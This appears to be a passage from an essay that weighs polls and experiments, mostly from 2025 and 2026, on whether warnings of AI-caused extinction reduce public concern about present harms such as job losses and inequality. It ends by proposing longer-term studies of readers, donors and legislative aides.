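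The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI's risks. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious wish to find that such warnings fail. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing and independent audits, could also help prevent a catastrophe.

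Warnings of extinction were the least compelling in this test, although some critics fear they are too compelling. Google searches fit the same pattern. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement on extinction, and that searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news outlets covered suicides linked to chatbots. They warn that search figures are volatile and do not predict lasting engagement.

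Messages about inequality also did badly, and none of the six themes was discrimination or surveillance, so the results are less encouraging for the AI ethics community than they first seem. People apparently respond to what could happen to them or their families, whether or not it has happened yet. Mass unemployment caused by AI is a forecast too, but people can easily imagine losing their own jobs.

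The study has further limits as evidence on distraction. The scores are relative, so the lowest-ranked message may still persuade many people, and people who say a message would make them sign a petition may not sign one. The researchers also did not test whether reading about extinction weakened the messages about jobs. Still, the results show that existential risk draws less attention than competing concerns, which makes it a less plausible source of distraction.

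### Polls after September 2026

In September 2026, warnings of extinction reached far more people than an experiment with five headlines could. No available poll shows that concern about present harms fell afterward. But pollsters had rarely asked the same question before and after the warnings, so the polls are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Two poll questions allow a comparison over time. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll ending on 20 September thought AI was having a negative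 impact on society, up from 36% in August. That rise is within the normal error of such polls, but a large fall would have shown up.

Both questions are broad, so someone who says that AI is bad for society may be thinking of job losses, deepfakes or the end of the world. If concern about one of these fell while concern about another rose, the answers could stay the same.

Other polls from the same weeks asked about specific dangers but had no earlier figure for comparison. In a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About as many said the same of protecting workers. AP-NORC's own account of the results, *Most adults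 think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), gives the two concerns equal prominence.

The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked which consequences of AI carried a "high risk". In The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, the results are:

| Consequence of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
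| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humans become extinct | 33% |

The 33% here is compatible with Quinnipiac's 73%, which includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned; 38% were "very" concerned. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own. Even more worried that people would use it to harm others, and concern about jobs remained widespread.

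The same people often have both worries. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of rising inequality. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this concern has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has hardly changed. If fear of extinction displaced other concerns, liberals would be the most likely to have lost interest in inequality, but Democrats, at least, have not. But political outlook probably influences both answers, so this is weak evidence about cause and effect.

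Earlier polls also show the two concerns rising together. Between March and June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43%. Over the same months, the share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and about dependence on technology from 45% to 50%. But the share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell to 31%, from 48% the previous August. That drop covers a longer period, and other measures of worry about work have since risen. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology will make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year before.

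Even people who believe AI is likely to cause human extinction may not treat it as a priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 voters taken just before the summer of 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2% did both. A belief that changes so few people's priorities can do little to displace other issues, though public attention in September may have increased its effect.

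### How far this counts against the argument

The experiments and polls together are good evidence that warnings of extinction don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about what people remember, give money to or vote for, and they hardly bear on whether work on catastrophe takes up legislators' time or donors' money, which has to be judged from the institutional evidence. Arvind Narayanan, who has long stressed AI's ordinary harms, responded to Hoes and Gilardi's article by saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he thinks the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often helped each other in policy despite their reluctance to work together.

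A better experiment on the public would last months and separate two things that critics often combine. Newspapers can add stories about catastrophe to their coverage of present harms, or they can print them instead. Researchers could send people a free daily news digest for six months and assign them at random to one of three versions:

- **Present harms:** four stories a week about harms that AI already does.
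- **Added:** the same four stories, plus four about catastrophe.
- **Replaced:** two stories about present harms and two about catastrophe.

At the end, the researchers would ask participants which problems with AI the government should tackle, before naming any themselves. They would then give each participant $10 to divide between charities. Suppose people who read the first version gave an average of $4 to a charity for victims of present harms. If people who read the added version also gave $4 but those who read the replaced version gave $3, the warnings themselves would be harmless, and the drop would come from editors leaving out the other stories. If people who read the added version gave only $3, the critics would also be right that the warnings themselves make readers care less about present harms.

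Such a study would need one main hypothesis, to avoid a large adjustment for multiple tests. It would also need groups roughly four times the size of those in Study 3 to reliably detect a fall of 0.2 points on Hoes and Gilardi's scales. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce the number needed.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much it helps to interview the same people twice. The center interviewed 1,241 Americans in both the spring and summer of 2026. Opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 percentage points, and separate samples would have had to be nearly twice as large to estimate that rise as precisely. In the summer, 69% expected AI to harm privacy, 61% children's safety online and 58% employment. If the center asked the same people these questions again, it could measure whether those who became more afraid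 of extinction after September had become less worried about these other harms.

Testing editors, donors and legislators would require a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group of legislative aides to a briefing on catastrophic risks and the other half to a briefing on an unrelated subject. A month later, people harmed by welfare software would ask all the aides for a meeting, and the researchers would count how many in each half agreed.
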